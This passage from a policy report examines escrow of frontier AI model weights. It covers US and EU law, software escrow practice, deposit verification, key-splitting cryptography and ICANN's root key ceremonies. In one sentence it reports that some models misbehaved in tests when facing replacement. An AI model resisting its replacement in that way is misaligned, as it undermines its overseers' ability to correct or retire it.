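Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unreleased ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes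 the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Like S. 2938, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January unless it becomes law, so any new version will probably have to be introduced in the next Congress. The planned changes that Lau and colleagues list include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but not a duty to supply weights.

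### Trade secrets and compensation

A US law that compelled developers to deposit weights would have to satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to register pesticides. It objected to a law that let the agency use the data when considering rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

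The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so if the agency used or disclosed data submitted in those years, that could be a taking. From 1978, companies knew in advance what the agency might do with their data, so by applying for a registration they accepted those terms and could not claim compensation for a use the terms allowed.

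This suggests that a deposit law should set out its terms before developers submit anything, and should apply to future models. An authority that promised never to open a deposit and later reversed that promise would be in a much weaker position.

Advance notice may not be enough, though. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a scheme that made them set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court found a taking and rejected the comparison with *Monsanto*. It said that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit the government could trade for the growers' property, and noted that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. An AI developer would argue that selling access to software is ordinary business, like selling raisins, while the government would argue that a model able to help with weapons is closer to a pesticide. The government's argument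 seems stronger for the few models that anyone would want in escrow, but no ruling on weights settles the question.

If the authority lost the argument, the scheme might still survive, because the usual remedy is money. A sealed and encrypted copy leaves the secret intact, so a court might find little to compensate until somebody opened it. If the authority then used the model for a week under supervision, it might owe something like a licence fee. If the weights leaked, the developer could claim most of the model's commercial value, so the authority has a good financial reason to accept supervised use instead of taking the files.

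### Whether weights are speech

Developers might also rely on the First Amendment. Several US courts have treated source code as protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Whether this extends to weights is disputed. Nobody writes the individual numbers or can read a message in them, and their main use is to make a machine work. In favor of protection, researchers publish and study weights, and a developer's training choices affect what a model outputs.

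The government can regulate weights even if they are speech. A rule that applies regardless of content must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at particular content faces a far stricter test. Requiring a deposit of every model above a certain computing threshold would probably fall under the milder test, but requiring one only from models that gave unwelcome political answers would fall under the stricter one.

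The speech objection is weaker against confidential escrow than against a ban on publishing weights. A ban stops a developer from communicating its weights to anyone, while a confidential deposit forces disclosure to someone but leaves the developer free to publish or withhold its model. The property objection to escrow looks more serious.

### What the Defense Production Act could reach

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president two powers that might matter in an AI emergency. The first is to make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence, a term that also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The second is to demand information from companies and inspect their records and property to carry out the Act. Many of the Act's powers are temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

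In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report, among other things, who held the weights and how the developers protected them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would help an authority find out what copies exist, which it needs to know before it can ask for one, but they would not let anyone run the models.

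A priority order could require a developer to serve the government before other customers. If a cyberattack overwhelmed federal networks, for example, an agency might use such an order to get computing time on a company's best model. This could meet the need to run a model without anyone moving its weights.

An order for the files themselves would be more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that sells access through an interface could argue that it does not supply copies of its weights. The president's separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities is broader, and a court might let him use it to obtain weights, but this is untested. The original Act also contained an explicit power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse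 in 1953, and a developer's lawyers would almost certainly cite that lapse in opposing an order.

### A developer abroad, a deleted model, a refusal, a delay

Governments have the least leverage over foreign developers. A non-EU developer of a general-purpose model generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, and the duty to give access can fall on that representative. But the representative is unlikely to have the weights, and the developer's own government may forbid their export. The Commission could fine the company or keep its model off the European market, but neither would restore access for a country that had already lost it. The US would have the same problem using the Defense Production Act against, say, a Chinese developer with no US staff or assets.

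Governments cannot obtain weights on demand once a developer has deleted them. Article 92 and its implementing regulation do not require a developer to keep the weights of a model it has withdrawn. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it has no equivalent rule for weights. Requiring developers to keep weights would cost much less than escrow, because storage is cheap and the files would stay where they already are. This would address routine deletion of old models, but it would be less reliable if a developer wanted to destroy evidence or lost both its systems and its backups in a fire.

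Penalties for refusal vary widely. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilfully disobeying a priority order under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, though its executives might take the prison term seriously. The government could also ask a court to order compliance. If the developer still refused despite these measures, officials would have to seize its machines and find someone who could operate them.

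Getting access to weights takes time even when the developer cooperates. In the EU, the AI Office has to consult the board, and the Commission has to write a decision and set a deadline that takes the developer's rights into account. The regulation sets no minimum deadline, so a request could in theory demand access within a day or so, but the developer may ask for an extension. If the developer refuses, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before imposing a fine, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

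Governments could shorten this delay without holding a copy of the weights by agreeing the form of access beforehand, clearing the staff who would use it, and practising with the developer once or twice a year. A drill would also show whether the developer could restore a model it had encrypted and taken out of service, as OpenAI did with its prototype.

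## What must be deposited, and how it is checked

If a developer has collapsed or refuses to cooperate, the authority depends on what the custodian holds. People who never worked on the model would have to get it running without the developer's help. Customers of ordinary software have faced the same problem for decades, and escrow companies that check deposits report that most are incomplete.

### The software escrow contract

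Business customers usually receive software as executable code, which a computer can run but a programmer can barely read. Anyone who wants to fix or upgrade the program needs its source code, which the supplier normally keeps secret.

Grey Matter, a software reseller, describes software escrow as a contract between a customer, a supplier and an escrow agent, under which the supplier periodically deposits source code with the agent. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code. These usually include the supplier's bankruptcy, its failure to support the customer and a change in the software's ownership, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. The parties can add any other scenario they agree on in advance, as NCC Group's *What's in Your Software Escrow Deposit?* (2021) notes, so they could include a public emergency. However, someone would have to judge whether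 an emergency had occurred, whereas a bankruptcy or sale can be confirmed from records.

Software that runs on the supplier's servers needs a different deposit, because the customer has never had a copy of the program. Grey Matter offers a service in which the escrow agent stores the administrator passwords to the live system and, optionally, the source code. Most AI models reach customers in the same way, but passwords would be of little use in many of the emergencies discussed earlier, because they give access to a system only while somebody is paying for the servers.

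### What survives a bankruptcy

In the 1980s, US bankruptcy law made these contracts unreliable. In *Lubrizol* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence, which ended the licensee's right to use the technology. Congress responded with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

Under section 365(n), a licensee whose licence is rejected can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties without deducting its losses. The trustee, who manages the bankrupt company's property, must then hand over the licensed material if the contract provides for that, and must not stop the licensee from getting it from somebody else.

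That party can be an escrow agent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988), describes an escrow agreement as one of the side agreements the section protects and gives source code as an example of the material a licensee can claim.

The protection covers only what existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The trustee owes the licensee no later improvements, so an outdated deposit may stay that way. The trustee can also still undo certain earlier transfers, which could put a deposit at risk if a failing developer made it shortly before the filing.

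Section 365(n) protects licensees, and a public authority with only a right to receive a deposit might not count as one. The escrow agreement could solve this by granting the authority a licence that begins when the trigger condition is met. The committee's report supports this, since it says the section covers licences that depend on a future event, such as the approval of a drug. The weights would also have to qualify as intellectual property under the Act, whose definition includes trade secrets and so probably covers weights a developer has kept confidential.

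### What financial regulators expect of escrow

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on third party relationships* advises US banks that buy software to consider an escrow clause giving them access to the source code and programs if, for example, the supplier becomes insolvent.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, discusses escrow as part of planning for a "stressed exit", in which a firm must leave a supplier that has failed. According to the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, escrow may let a firm keep using a technology for a transitional period, even if it is not a long-term solution. The PRA also expects firms to identify the assets and skills they would need, test their exit plan as far as they reasonably can, and decide who may activate it.

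An authority could use escrowed weights to keep a hospital service running for some weeks while it finds a replacement. This arrangement would be a poor way to run the service for years, because the authority would have no research staff to improve the model.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US regulators set common standards for inspecting banks, issued a revised handbook in 2024 that covers software escrow. According to Escode's *Navigating the New FFIEC Software Escrow Guidance* (2024), the handbook says that banks should check every year that the agent holds the current version, and that the agreement should provide assurance that the source code can be turned into a working program. Escode, which sells escrow services, calls these "new requirements" and warns of penalties, but the Federal Reserve (2024) told banks that the handbook imposed no new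 requirements and described practices that examiners review.

### How often deposits turn out to be incomplete

Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, ran a large software escrow business until NCC Group bought that business in June 2021. By default, Iron Mountain's staff opened each deposit and compared it with the developer's list. If the developer had listed three CDs labelled A, B and C, they counted the CDs and read the labels.

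Customers could pay for more. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* describes five levels:

- **File list:** staff confirm that the files open and are free of viruses, and that the agent has the keys to any encrypted files.
- **Level 1:** they look for build instructions and list everything needed to recreate the developer's working environment.
- **Level 2:** they build the program from the deposit.
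- **Level 3:** they compare the result with the program the customer is running.
- **Level 4:** they recreate the live environment and test whether the program works in it.

Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76% of deposits sent for analysis were incomplete, that 92% of examined deposits needed further input from the developer before staff could build the program, and that 38% had no configuration or build instructions. The FAQ gives no date or sample size for these figures, which probably predate the 2021 sale, and the company was selling verification. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since customers might pay for checks mainly on complicated software. But even if the true share were half as large, more than one in three deposits would be incomplete.

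The 92% figure is the most worrying for weight escrow because those deposits needed the developer's help, and an authority would open an escrowed model precisely when the developer could not or would not help.

### What a usable model deposit contains

There is little independent guidance on what to put in a model deposit. The most detailed list comes from another vendor, Codekeeper, which sells "AI escrow" to businesses. The list, in Jordaan's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, includes model versions, weights, training data, prompts, automated workflows and deployment settings. Jordaan also reports that almost none of the deposits Codekeeper checks for the first time are complete or usable.

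Jordaan is right that weights alone are not enough, but the Fable 5 shutdown is a poor example to use in promoting her product. A customer can deposit only what it has, so its own escrow could have saved its prompts and workflows but not Fable 5.

A deposit made by the developer could include everything needed to run the model:

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | There is no model to run |
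| Architecture | Describes the model's layers and how they connect | Engineers must work out how the numbers fit together |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces the model reads | The output is gibberish |
| Inference code | Loads the weights and produces output | Engineers must write their own |
| Adapters | Add small sets of weights for particular tasks | The model loses those specialised skills |
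| System prompts | Give standing instructions ahead of the user's text | The model behaves differently from the public service |
| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers, usually as separate models | Dangerous requests meet fewer barriers |
| Hardware requirements | Specify the chips, memory and network connections | The authority may prepare the wrong machines |
| Documentation | Explains how to start, test and operate the system | Staff lose time on trial and error |

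Some gaps in a deposit are obvious at once. With the wrong tokenizer, the number that meant "hospital" in training might now stand for a comma, and the model's output would be clearly broken. A missing system prompt is harder to notice because the model still answers fluently. Investigators studying why a public service had given dangerous advice could test the model without its prompt for days and reach the wrong conclusion.

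The safety classifiers should be deposited separately from the main model, so that the authority can run the model with or without them. A hospital service would need the classifiers, but someone studying what a thief could do with the weights would want to switch them off.

The hardware can be harder to find than the files. Mistral Large 4 takes up about 2,100 gigabytes. Spread across chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the weights alone need

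2,100 ÷ 80 = 26.25, so at least 27 chips.

These chips commonly come in servers of eight, so the authority would need four servers, and more to handle many users at once. The inference code has to divide the model among these chips, and it usually depends on particular versions of other software. The deposit should contain those versions too, because they may no longer be available to download in an emergency.

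If the model searches the web or uses an outside database, the developer can deposit the code that connects to the service but not the service itself. Training data is on Jordaan's list, but a finished model can run without it. Including it would help investigators trace where a behaviour came from, but it would also make the deposit much larger and lead to more disputes over licences.

### How often the developer must deposit a new copy

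Iron Mountain recommends testing every update to software that a customer cannot do without. For less critical software, customers typically ask for a test at each major release or bug fix. Jordaan says Codekeeper copies its customers' material every day.

The developer could deposit new weights with every release, and deposit the prompts, classifiers and code, which are mostly tiny files compared with the weights, whenever they change. A fixed schedule would work less well. Copying the weights every day would be wasteful if they had not changed. If a developer released a new version every month but made a deposit every three months, the custodian's copy would be two releases behind by the end of each quarter.

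Testing the files takes much more work and equipment than sending them. A custodian that ran a full test on every release would need those four servers each time, and people to operate them. It could run the full test on major releases and check only the changed parts of the rest, but it might then miss a fault that appears only when the parts run together.

### Checking that the file is unchanged and still there

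A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly be different. The developer can record the hash when it makes the deposit, and the custodian can recalculate it later to check that the file hasn't changed. Recalculating the hash for 2.1 terabytes would take 35 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte per second.

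A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the developer recorded the hash, but not that the file contains a working model. It also proves little to someone checking remotely, because a custodian that had lost the file could repeat the old hash.

An outside auditor can check that the custodian still has the file without needing to see it. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes one method. The owner divides the file into blocks and calculates a tag for each. The custodian stores the blocks and tags, and the owner keeps a small secret key. Later, an auditor picks some blocks at random, and the custodian has to combine them with their tags into a short proof. Without those blocks, the custodian cannot calculate a valid proof except by guessing their contents. The auditor uses the key to check the proof, though in one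 variant anyone can check it.

Suppose 1% of the blocks are missing. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a block that is still there, so the chance that 460 checks all miss the damage is about

0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098, or 1%.

The auditor therefore has about a 99% chance of finding a missing block. For a file of 10,000 blocks, the exact figure is slightly higher, 99.1%, because the auditor never picks the same block twice. A larger file does not need more checks, because the chance depends almost entirely on the share of blocks missing.

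Small losses are much harder to find. If only one block in 10,000 is missing, 460 checks have a 4.6% chance of finding it. Running new random checks every week raises that to about 91% within a year, which is still too low for a file that has to work. A deposit would be encrypted, and Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file.

Their remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks so that the owner can rebuild a few lost ones. A loss too large to repair affects so many blocks that random checks will probably find it. In their analysis, this cut the chance of undetected damage from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski developed a similar method at about the same time and called it "proof of retrievability", now a common term for such checks.

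### Checking that the deposit is the deployed model

A developer could deposit the wrong version by mistake, or a deliberately weakened one, and either would pass every check on the file. In ordinary software escrow, Iron Mountain could compare the rebuilt program with the copy on the customer's machine. Customers of a closed AI model have no copy, so the deposited model's answers have to be compared with those of the model customers use.

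An auditor could send prompts to the public service and record the answers, then run the same prompts on the deposited model and compare the results. The auditor should look like an ordinary customer, so that the developer cannot route the test prompts to a special version of the model. The auditor would also need the system prompt and settings in use at the time, because many services pick each word partly at random.

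Even with identical weights and settings, the answers may not match exactly. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds the result down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips are far more precise, but they perform billions of additions, in an order that can vary with the hardware and with how many requests arrive together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

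A test that required identical answers would reject good deposits, while one that accepted any similar answer might pass last month's version of the model. The auditor could do better by giving the deposited model the recorded answer one word at a time and comparing the probability it assigns to each next word with the public service's figure. Small differences would be normal, and the auditor could find their usual size by running one known model on several kinds of machine. However, this method requires the service to reveal its probabilities, and many services do not. The auditor might then need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the figures.

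Replaying prompts also means decrypting the weights, which creates the risk that escrow is supposed to limit. The PRA warns banks that testing exit plans can create the same problem, and gives data theft as an example. To reduce the risk, the auditor could run the replay test at the developer's site before sealing the deposit, then watch the developer encrypt the tested files and record the hash of the encrypted copy. After that, checks on the sealed file would be enough to show that the custodian still held the tested model. But chips and software change, so the custodian would occasionally have to rebuild the full system to check that the model still ran.

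### Keeping the weights without depositing them

A developer can also keep its old models without giving anybody else a copy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models that see "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, says these steps go beyond anything its author had seen at other AI companies.

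Anthropic made the commitment because some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have interests of their own. It also reported that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Although the commitment was not meant for emergencies, it would prevent the routine deletion that can make on-demand access impossible.

Keeping a model available to users takes more than storing its weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not committing to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

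Anthropic's commitment lasts only for the lifetime of the company, so it could end just when a collapse made the weights hard to reach. It does not define "significant internal use", and a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident might not qualify. It also gives outsiders no way to check that Anthropic is keeping it.

The "proof of retention" proposal is meant to solve this last problem. The developer would register a fingerprint of each model when it archived the files, then regularly publish a proof of retrievability that anybody could check. The author estimates that storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, well under 0.1% of the cost of training. The author acknowledges that a developer could register and keep a file full of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the original file was a real model.

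This is safer than escrow against theft because it creates no new copy to steal. The author calls it strictly safer, but that leaves out access, the main purpose of escrow. A developer could publish a valid proof and still refuse to hand over the weights. It could also encrypt the archived file and lose the key, and the proofs would still pass.

The proofs would be of some use against a developer that refused to hand over the weights. It could not credibly claim to have deleted a model the week after proving that it had the file, and a court could order it to produce the weights. If it did delete them, the next proof would fail, though with monthly proofs the authority might not find out for a month. A failed proof would be a reason to investigate, but it would not recover the weights. Proofs would also be of little help if the developer had collapsed or its government had forbidden it to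 export the weights.

Proof of retention could still weaken the case for escrow by making on-demand access more reliable. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the developer failed to supply the weights in 20% of the emergencies that required them. If a legal duty to keep the weights, backed by regular proofs, cut that share to 12%, the yearly chance that only escrow would help would fall from 0.5% to

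5% × 12% × 50% = 0.3%.

At the same 0.1% yearly risk of theft from the extra copy, escrow would then be worthwhile only if a theft cost less than three times what the copy would save, rather than five times.

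## Who holds the copy and who holds the keys

An organisation that holds both the encrypted weights and the key can open the deposit whenever it likes, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. Dividing the weights and key between organisations makes theft harder, but more people must then be available and agree before a lawful opening.

### Four custody designs

| Design | Who could open it alone | Who could block it | What one break-in yields |
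|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy at the developer, key shares outside | Nobody, though the developer has its own working copy | The developer, or several share holders together | An unreadable copy or one useless share |
| Private vault with copy and key | The vault company | The vault company | The whole model |
| Government vault with copy and key | The government | The government | The whole model |
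| Joint custody by several states | No single state | Enough states to leave too few shares | An unreadable copy or one useless share |

Keeping the encrypted copy at the developer adds the least risk. A thief who breaks in can already try to steal the working weights, and gains nothing from a second copy that needs an outside key. This design would help if the company collapsed but its data centre was intact, because officials could collect the file and open it without the company's passwords. The design fails if the developer deletes the file, even if proofs of retention reveal the deletion.

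Using a private vault company is the option closest to ordinary software escrow. The company can fail or be sold, as Iron Mountain's escrow business was in 2021. If it holds both the encrypted copy and the key, a dishonest employee could sell the model. Without the key, the worst the company can do is lose the copy or refuse to release it.

A government can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that companies cannot, but if it holds both the copy and the keys, nobody outside the government can stop it from opening the deposit. S. 2938 would allow this. Splitting the key between agencies protects less than it seems to if they answer to the same president, as both of the Clipper chip's key agents did. A court or a legislature's audit office would be a better key holder.

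Joint custody has been proposed before. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government option from 2008 or earlier for signing the internet's root directory, would have given two or more organisations a fragment of the signing key each. If the United States, Britain and France each held a share of the key to a deposit of model weights, and any two shares were enough to open it, Britain and France could do so over American objections. A country cut off from a model would want that arrangement, but Washington would be unlikely to license the export because of it. If all three shares were necessary, each state would have a veto and the cut-off country would be no better off.

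The states would also need somewhere to run the model after opening it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe computing facilities that rival governments all trust as "a tall order", and they doubt that existing AI chips can withstand well-resourced state attackers. They were writing about treaties between countries such as the US and China. Close allies might accept a site in one of their countries, with inspectors from the others.

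A developer could also combine these designs by leaving identical encrypted copies with a private vault and two governments, and giving the key shares to other organisations. No single holder could then block an opening by deleting its copy. The drawback is that a thief who steals an encrypted copy can open it if its key leaks ten years later, even if the custodians have since changed the key on their own copies.

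### Splitting a key

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it, because someone with half the digits has only the other half to guess, and losing one piece makes the key unusable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

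1. The developer makes the key the height of a line at x = 0 and picks a random slope, here 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x.
2. It calculates one point for each holder. f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. The shares are 10, 2 and 5.
3. The developer hands out the shares and erases the key and the slope.
4. In an emergency, the first two holders combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. So the slope is 3.
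5. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key.

The first holder knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 1, the slope would be 9. Every possible key fits some slope, so the holder can't rule out any key from one share, however powerful their computer is.

Real keys are much larger, up to 78 digits for a common type, but the method is the same. To require three shares, the developer uses a curve with an x² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. The shares are tiny because the developer splits the key rather than the terabytes of weights.

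### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir's method exposes the whole key to the machine that combines the shares. If several deposits use the same key, an operator who copies it can open all of them without asking the holders again. Threshold decryption avoids this because each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption and sends back only the result.

This works with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the private key can decrypt it. The developer encrypts the weights with an ordinary single-use key, then encrypts that short key with the holders' public key, while the matching private key stays divided among them.

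In the toy example, the private key is still 7, with the same shares, but the calculations below are modulo 23. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which becomes 13. To lock the file key, the developer picks a random number, say 2, and calculates 13² = 169, which becomes 8. The developer disguises the file key with this 8, erases the 8, and stores 2² = 4 beside the disguised key. Removing the disguise requires recovering the 8, which is easy with the private key because 4⁷ also becomes 8.

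The first two holders can calculate 4⁷ together without either of them learning the 7:

- The first holder, whose share is 10, returns 4¹⁰, which becomes 6.
- The second holder, whose share is 2, returns 4² = 16.
- The combining machine calculates 6² ÷ 16 and gets 8. (To check, 8 × 16 = 128 and 6² = 36 both leave a remainder of 13.)

The squaring and the division come from the formula for the line's height at 0, which is twice its height at 1 minus its height at 2. Here that gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

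No existing computer can work out a holder's share from the holder's answer when the numbers are of realistic size. A large quantum computer could, and a thief might keep the file for decades, so a real scheme would need a quantum-resistant version.

With threshold decryption, opening one company's deposit in an emergency leaves all the others encrypted. The opened weights are no longer protected, because the combining machine obtains the file key for that deposit and can decrypt the model.

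### Exposing a false share

A holder might hand in the wrong number, by mistake or on purpose. If the second holder gives 4 instead of 2, the sum becomes 2 × 10 − 4 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The key 5 doesn't work, and the first holder cannot prove who was at fault. In an emergency, this could waste hours.

Verifiable secret sharing solves the problem. In the version Paul Feldman published in 1987, the developer also publishes two numbers when it divides the key. In the example these are 2⁷ and 2³ modulo 23, or 13 and 8. Anyone can test the second holder's share by calculating 13 × 8² = 832, which is 4 modulo 23. The true share, 2, passes because 2² = 4, and the false share, 4, fails because 2⁴ = 16.

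Holders can run the same test when they receive their shares, which would reveal whether the developer had given them invalid ones. The published 13 is also the public key, so an auditor who watches the developer encrypt the deposit can check that these shares will open it. In threshold decryption, the holders never show their shares, so each must instead send a short mathematical proof with its answer.

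### How many shares to require

A higher threshold makes the deposit harder to steal and harder to open. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to an attacker and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the authority calls, and that these events are independent. With a threshold of two out of three, attackers succeed if they get at least two shares:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.73%.

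The opening fails if at least two holders are unreachable:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Shares needed | Attackers get the key | Authority cannot open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

Requiring every share is a bad idea for emergency access, because one holder on a long flight can block it. Three of five is better than two of three on both counts, but it adds two more holders to vet and keep in touch with. Openings would fail more often than the table shows, because a holder who can be reached may still refuse.

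### Why separate holders may fail together

The figures in the table hold only if the holders are independent. Suppose two of the three work for the same company, so that one break-in exposes both of their shares. The chance of a breach goes back up to 5%, about seven times the figure in the table. If the two are also unreachable at the same time, the chance of a failed opening returns to 10%, and the third holder reduces neither risk.

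A shared government has a similar effect. Five companies in one country may each have excellent security, but one law or secret court order could force them all to hand over their shares or forbid them all from doing so.

Suppliers are easier to overlook. If all five holders keep their shares in the same model of device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every share, the total risk for a threshold of three out of five is

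1% + 99% × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%,

nearly ten times the figure in the table. Adding more holders with the same device would barely reduce it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply the obvious remedy to network links, requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. Holders of key shares could likewise buy their equipment from at least two suppliers.

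### The internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has run a system of divided control over a cryptographic key since 2010. Computers find websites through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Each level of the system authenticates the one below it, and one root key authenticates the top level.

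ICANN manages this key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it, at two sites in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a module. They must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. They insert their smartcards one at a time and must stay while the module is active. The policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344 and publishes it, so the PIN adds no protection and security depends on people being in the room.

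Seven other outsiders hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to restore it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Weight escrow could easily adopt this rule, and the rule would matter more there. ICANN could make a new root key if it lost the old one entirely, though changing over would be painful, whereas the deposit would be useless if escrow holders lost too many shares after a developer's collapse.

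Staff use the root key at scheduled ceremonies led by an administrator and watched by internal and external witnesses. IANA publishes the script beforehand and broadcasts the ceremony live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) has the recording and audit footage from 11 February 2026, when the participants signed the keys for the second quarter. IANA had reserved the next day in case something went wrong. Small departures from the script seem to be common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer reports a ceremony with no exceptions to the script, the first the officer had seen in two years in the role.

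A bigger problem arose in February 2020. The day before a ceremony in California, staff doing routine maintenance found that they could not open one of the two safes because part of its lock would not retract (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*). The outside participants had already flown in. A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On 15 February, Davies (2020), the ICANN vice president in charge, announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start around midnight UTC, which was about three days late.

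The delay did no harm, because the ceremonies produce signatures well before anyone needs them. Davies (2020) pointed out in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that IANA could also have moved to its replica site in Virginia. An emergency opening of model weights would leave no time for such a delay. The current policy requires IANA to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is sensible for a quarterly routine but far too slow for emergency access. An escrow scheme would have to keep holders on call and practise at short notice.

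Two months after the safe jammed, the pandemic kept the Crypto Officers from travelling. Their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each officer keeps the key to a box. IANA therefore considered asking three officers to send in their keys, or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the cards in their owners' absence would "shatter confidence" in the system.

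Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent their keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them. The ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to repeat the exercise soon. The officers had consented and the broadcast let outsiders watch, so this was probably the best choice available. But for that ceremony, a safeguard that normally relied on separate organisations relied on ICANN's staff alone. The episode also showed that people who control the building can use a drill to bypass the officers. Escrow holders should keep their shares somewhere the custodian can't reach, and the agreement should settle in advance whether a holder may hand a share to someone else.

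Threshold decryption would let holders take part from home, since they need to send only a result. But their devices would have to connect to a network, at least briefly, which would give hackers a way in that a safe in California does not.

ICANN has also run into the supplier problem. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN dropped a root key made in 2023 because its hardware modules were nearing the end of their support and it had to change vendor. It made a new key in 2024 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, says in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. A deposit that has to last ten years will probably outlive the devices that guard its key, so the custodians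 need a plan for moving the key shares to new devices.

### What it takes to keep out a state

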